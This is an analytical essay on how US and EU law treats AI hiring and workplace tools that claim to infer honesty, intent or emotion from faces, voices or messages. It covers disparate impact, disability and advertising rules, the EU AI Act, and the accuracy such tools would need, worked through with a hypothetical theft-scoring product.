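President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate impact cases, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional.

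The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or discard them and deny promotions because of race. To spare employers this choice, the Office would treat tests as "presumptively job-related" and require only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose.

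On that reading, an employer might defend a theft score without any study showing that it works. Reducing theft is a valid purpose, and the employer could argue that it was rational to buy a product sold for that purpose. An applicant could reply that random scores are arbitrary, but would have to prove that the scores were random, usually with data the vendor holds.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Agencies have already changed their practices in response. In July the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, planned to rescind the Guidelines in November, effective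 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

Rescinding the Guidelines would leave the applicant's claim and the employer's defence in the statute but remove the accepted method of proving that defence. The National Law Review considers it an open question whether judges will keep using the validation principles, and advises employers to keep their records. Employers could end up worse off, because they would lose the partial protection that a study following the Guidelines gave them. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statutory test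 for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

States have taken different approaches (Epstein Becker Green, 2026). California's civil rights rules now let agencies consider whether anyone tested an automated hiring system for bias, and Connecticut will let courts consider similar evidence. Texas requires proof that an employer used AI with intent to discriminate. None of these standards tests validity, since a random score would easily pass a bias audit.

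Lawsuits may produce better evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a maker of applicant screening software, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that legal privilege may protect bias tests prepared for the company's lawyers. But the applicants can still obtain the underlying data on how the tools perform. An applicant challenging an honesty score would need this kind of data.

### Disability law

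The Americans with Disabilities Act limits employers' questions and medical examinations without requiring a comparison between groups. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may ask whether applicants can do the job, but may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. An employer may medically examine current employees only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

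The leading case on psychological tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). The rent-to-own chain made employees who wanted management jobs answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it had scored the answers only for vocational purposes. The Seventh Circuit still held that the test was a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and was likely to keep people with such illnesses from being promoted.

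The employer's purpose was therefore not decisive, though it nearly is under the Massachusetts lie detector statute. But the court accepted the EEOC's view that tests of honesty, preferences and habits are not medical examinations. A written honesty test is therefore probably not a medical examination. Software that judges honesty from a tremor, a flat expression or a lack of eye contact is more likely to count as one, because those are also symptoms.

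On October 6, 2026, the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint with California's Civil Rights Department about Emotify, a hiring test from Criteria Corporation. Emotify asks applicants to match faces to emotions as a measure of emotional intelligence. In an argument like the one in *Karraker*, the ACLU says the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism, so it is probably a medical examination that employers may not require before an offer. The complaint asks for an investigation, and nobody has ruled on it.

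In Emotify, the applicant reads the emotions and the software scores the answers, so it seems to fall outside the EU and California bans, which concern inferences about people's own emotions. It is still open to the objection from Barrett and colleagues that faces do not reliably show what people feel. If they are right, an applicant who does not match a scowl with anger may have given a reasonable answer.

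Disability law also covers tests that are not medical. An employer must justify a test that screens out people with disabilities, and must give tests in a way that measures the relevant skill rather than an impairment of hearing, speech or movement. The second rule requires a test to be valid for the person taking it, which average results across a group cannot establish.

*AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (Fisher Phillips, 2025) describes a 2025 complaint involving a Deaf Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit, called D.K. in the filings. D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager, which required a HireVue interview. D.K. asked for captions typed by a person and alleges that Intuit refused, leaving only less accurate automatic captions. D.K. did not get the job, and the lawyer Brenner reports that the feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

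If that account is right, the interview measured D.K.'s access to the questions. Intuit denies the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment for this job. The ACLU filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC in March 2025, and neither agency appears to have announced a finding.

### Proof for advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a statute against deceptive business practices, and has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In a May 2023 policy statement, it applied this requirement to biometric technology, including products that claim to determine personality, aptitude or demeanour. A vendor may not advertise accuracy without evidence, or rely on tests that do not reflect real conditions. A claim that holds only for some groups can also be deceptive if the vendor does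 not say so.

The FTC used this approach against IntelliVision in December 2024. The company had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of those images. IntelliVision settled.

This is the only US rule here that directly requires a product to do what its seller claims, even if the product treats every group alike. But the rule applies to the claim, so a vendor can comply by promising less. One that replaces "detects dishonest applicants" with "supports better hiring decisions" has little to prove and can sell the same software. Applicants cannot sue under the statute, and the FTC decides which complaints to pursue. The ACLU has filed a complaint with the FTC about another vendor, Aon, over the effect of its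 personality tests on applicants with disabilities.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a pending case, two job applicants rely on a different statute. They argue that a vendor's hiring scores are consumer reports, like those of a credit bureau. If they win, the vendor would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy. That duty is easier to apply to facts, such as a past job, than to predictions.

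### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

From December 2027 the AI Act's high-risk rules will require hiring software to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its use. Vendors must test the software before sale against measures chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions, including for particular groups where appropriate. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Vendors must also state what they assume the data measure, so a vendor that trains its software on recruiters' impressions of integrity should have to admit that it has no record of who was honest.

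The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum, and the vendors of most hiring tools assess their own compliance. Until technical standards, regulators or courts define "appropriate", it could mean anything from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect. The duty to publish accuracy figures may matter more at first, because an employer that reads "sensitivity 60%" in the instructions will find it hard to claim later that it trusted the result.

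### One invented product under every law

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that analyses an applicant's face, voice and words in a recorded interview and scores how likely the person is to steal from the employer. The tool does not name any emotion. The vendor advertises that the tool exposes thieves, and a private retailer rejects everyone who scores above a threshold. The table shows how these laws would probably treat the tool.

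| Law | Likely result | Would proof of accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal polygraph act | Illegal if a court finds the tool "similar" to the listed devices | No |
| Massachusetts lie detector law | Almost certainly illegal | No |
| New York lie detector law | Unclear, because the tool scores intent and not the truth of a statement | No |
| California lie detector law | The retailer may ask, with written notice, but may not insist | No |
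| California's 2026 ban | Probably does not apply, because it leaves out applicants | No |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Disputed; illegal if the tool infers fear or if the ban covers intentions | No |
| EU platform work rules | Illegal for a platform if intent counts as a psychological state | No |
| Illinois, Texas and Colorado biometric laws | Legal with consent | No |
| Illinois and Maryland interview laws | Legal with consent | No |
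| GDPR | Legal only with a lawful basis, which the retailer would struggle to show | Somewhat |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Legal if the vendor meets the duties | Yes, but with no fixed minimum |
| Title VII | Legal unless it has a disparate impact | Yes, once an applicant shows one |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Legal unless it is a medical examination or screens out disabled people | Only against the second objection |
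| FTC's advertising rule | The vendor needs evidence for its claim about thieves | Yes |

If the vendor analysed only a transcript, most of the bans would no longer apply, but Massachusetts would still prohibit the tool. The laws on discrimination, disability and advertising would also still apply.

### How accurate the tool would have to be

Suppose the retailer wants at least half of the people it rejects to be real thieves. That is not a demanding standard, since it accepts one wrongly rejected applicant for every thief. The number of thieves flagged must then equal the number of honest people flagged. With *s* for sensitivity, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

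*s* × *b* = *f* × (1 − *b*), so *f* = (*s* × *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The tool flags 80% of applicants who intend to steal, and at least half of the applicants it flags must intend to steal. If 1% of applicants intend to steal, a pool of 10,000 contains 100 of them, and the tool flags 80. It may then flag at most 80 of the 9,900 honest applicants, a false positive rate of 0.81%. If 10% intend to steal, it flags 800 of 1,000 and may flag at most 800 of the 9,000 honest applicants, a rate of 8.9%.

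The integrity test that the Office of Technology Assessment examined in 1990 had a similar sensitivity. Its false positive rate was 58%, about 70 times the limit at the lower base rate, though undetected thieves probably inflated the 58% figure. Software that judged statements with the average accuracy reported in the review by Loconte and colleagues would wrongly flag about 26% of honest people, roughly three times the limit even at the higher base rate.

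The National Research Council's accuracy index, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gives another way to express the same limits. If the scores of thieves and of honest people each follow a bell curve of equal width, the tool needs an index of about 0.94 when 10% of the people tested are thieves, and about 0.99 when 1% are. The median for polygraph tests in the laboratory was 0.86.

The retailer could instead raise the threshold and accept that most thieves will pass. If the tool catches 20% of thieves and 1% of applicants are thieves, its false positive rate can be at most 0.2%, which means wrongly flagging no more than two in every 1,000 honest applicants.

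### What a fair test would require

No law in the table specifies how to test a claim about intent, but research on polygraphs and lie detection software suggests what such a test would need.

Validating a claim to detect intent would need ground truth, which is harder to establish for intent than for a lie. In the best field study, as in the better ones on integrity tests, the employer would hire people whatever their score, and researchers would record who later stole. The staff who investigate thefts must not see the scores, or they will watch the flagged employees more closely and catch more of them. But this would measure theft, not intent. Someone who steals after eight months may not have planned to at the interview, and someone who did plan to may never get the chance. Researchers could create intent in an experiment by telling some participants to plan a theft, but people who follow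 instructions have little to fear from being caught. A vendor that has only the field study should claim to predict theft, not to detect intent.

The test must also use new people and a new setting. The vendor should fix the threshold first, then test the tool with different questions at a company that contributed no training data. Small losses of accuracy matter a great deal. If the false positive rate in the 1% example rises from 0.8% to 1.6%, the share of flagged applicants who are thieves falls from half to about a third.

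Error rates by group are a separate requirement. An overall false positive rate of 0.8% could combine a rate of 0.5% for native speakers with 3% for everyone else. Because false positives are so rare, researchers would need about 2,900 honest applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. Few employers could find that many applicants who stutter or are autistic, so the vendor would have to pool data or leave such applicants out of the scoring.

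The last comparison is with a structured interview, in which trained people ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers. Two hiring rules could choose the same number of people from one pool, one using the interview alone and the other adding the theft score. If the people chosen with the theft score do not steal measurably less, analysing applicants' faces has not helped the employer.

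Meeting these requirements takes a lot of data. If 1% of hires steal, an employer would have to hire about 10,000 people to observe 100 thieves, and more if it catches only some of them. A few large retailers might manage this over several years, and vendors could combine data from many clients.

### Intent in employees' messages

Insider-risk software is used to identify staff who may leak data, commit fraud or harm colleagues, and some of it scans messages. According to a press description cited in the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis, Teramind lets clients set thresholds for alerts about "toxic communication tone or language" and track the sharing of sensitive files. Its more than 10,000 client companies decide what to do when someone crosses a threshold.

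The bans mostly do not cover software that scans employees' messages. The European Commission reads the EU ban as excluding text, and US lie detector laws concern tests, while writing an email to a colleague hardly resembles a test. California's ban covers text and current employees, but only if the tool infers an emotional state. An alert for hostility comes close to that, but an alert for "intent to leak" probably does not. In the EU, the GDPR still requires a lawful basis and a purpose that justifies reading the messages.

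The base rate is lower than in hiring, which makes false positives a bigger problem. If 10 of 10,000 employees plan to leak secrets and the software finds eight of them, it can wrongly flag at most eight of the other 9,990 if half its flags are to be right. That is a false positive rate of 0.08%. Errors also accumulate when software scores every message. An employee who writes 50 messages a day sends about 12,500 a year. Even if the software misreads only one message in 10,000, a company with 10,000 such employees will get around 12,500 false alerts a year.

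Insider-risk software has an advantage over the polygraph because an employer can often check an alert. If the software flags a message about taking a client list to a competitor, the company's logs may show whether the employee copied the list. A false alert then wastes some of an investigator's time and intrudes somewhat on the employee's privacy, but the employee keeps the job. The advantage disappears if managers treat the alert as a finding, or if the employee has only sounded disloyal and there is nothing to check. For many purposes, the employer could monitor the copying directly without analyzing messages.

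### Flat bans or proof of validity

The first argument for a flat ban is that it is easier to enforce. An official has to show only that an employer used the tool, whereas a dispute over validity requires experts, years of data and the vendor's cooperation. Evidence from sellers also tends to overstate how well the product works, as it did with integrity tests.

A ban may also last longer than a validity standard. Title VII's standard has not changed since 1991, but within two years the government's interpretation shifted from requiring documented studies to presuming that tests are job-related. Officials would find it harder to interpret the polygraph act's ban on requesting a test as allowing such requests. But the definitions in a ban become outdated, while a rule about validity also covers new methods. The federal list of devices dates from 1988 and New York's law covers only the voice,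 so software that uses other signals can fall outside both.

Supporters of validity tests object that a ban would exclude even a tool that worked. Without such a tool, employers rely on interviewers' impressions of who looks honest, which nobody validates either. A ban can also prevent the research that might justify lifting it. In Massachusetts, an employer would break the law by asking an applicant to take part in the field study described above.

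For now, this disagreement makes little practical difference to tools that infer honesty or intent. No published system comes close to a false positive rate as low as 0.8%, so a strict validity rule would exclude them all. A weak validity rule would be worse than a ban or a strict rule, because it would let a vendor advertise legal approval for a score that is usually wrong about the people it flags. The European data protection bodies' 2021 proposal to ban AI systems without proven validity falls between a ban and a weak rule, because it would allow products that met the standard.

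If a tool ever met the standard, the two approaches would lead to different results, and whether it should be allowed might depend on what it infers. Workers' privacy would still be a reason to ban an accurate emotion detector. The case for allowing an accurate theft score would be stronger, since employers have a legitimate interest in not hiring thieves. But employers using it would still reject people for something they had not done, and an applicant with no record of theft would have no way to disprove the score.
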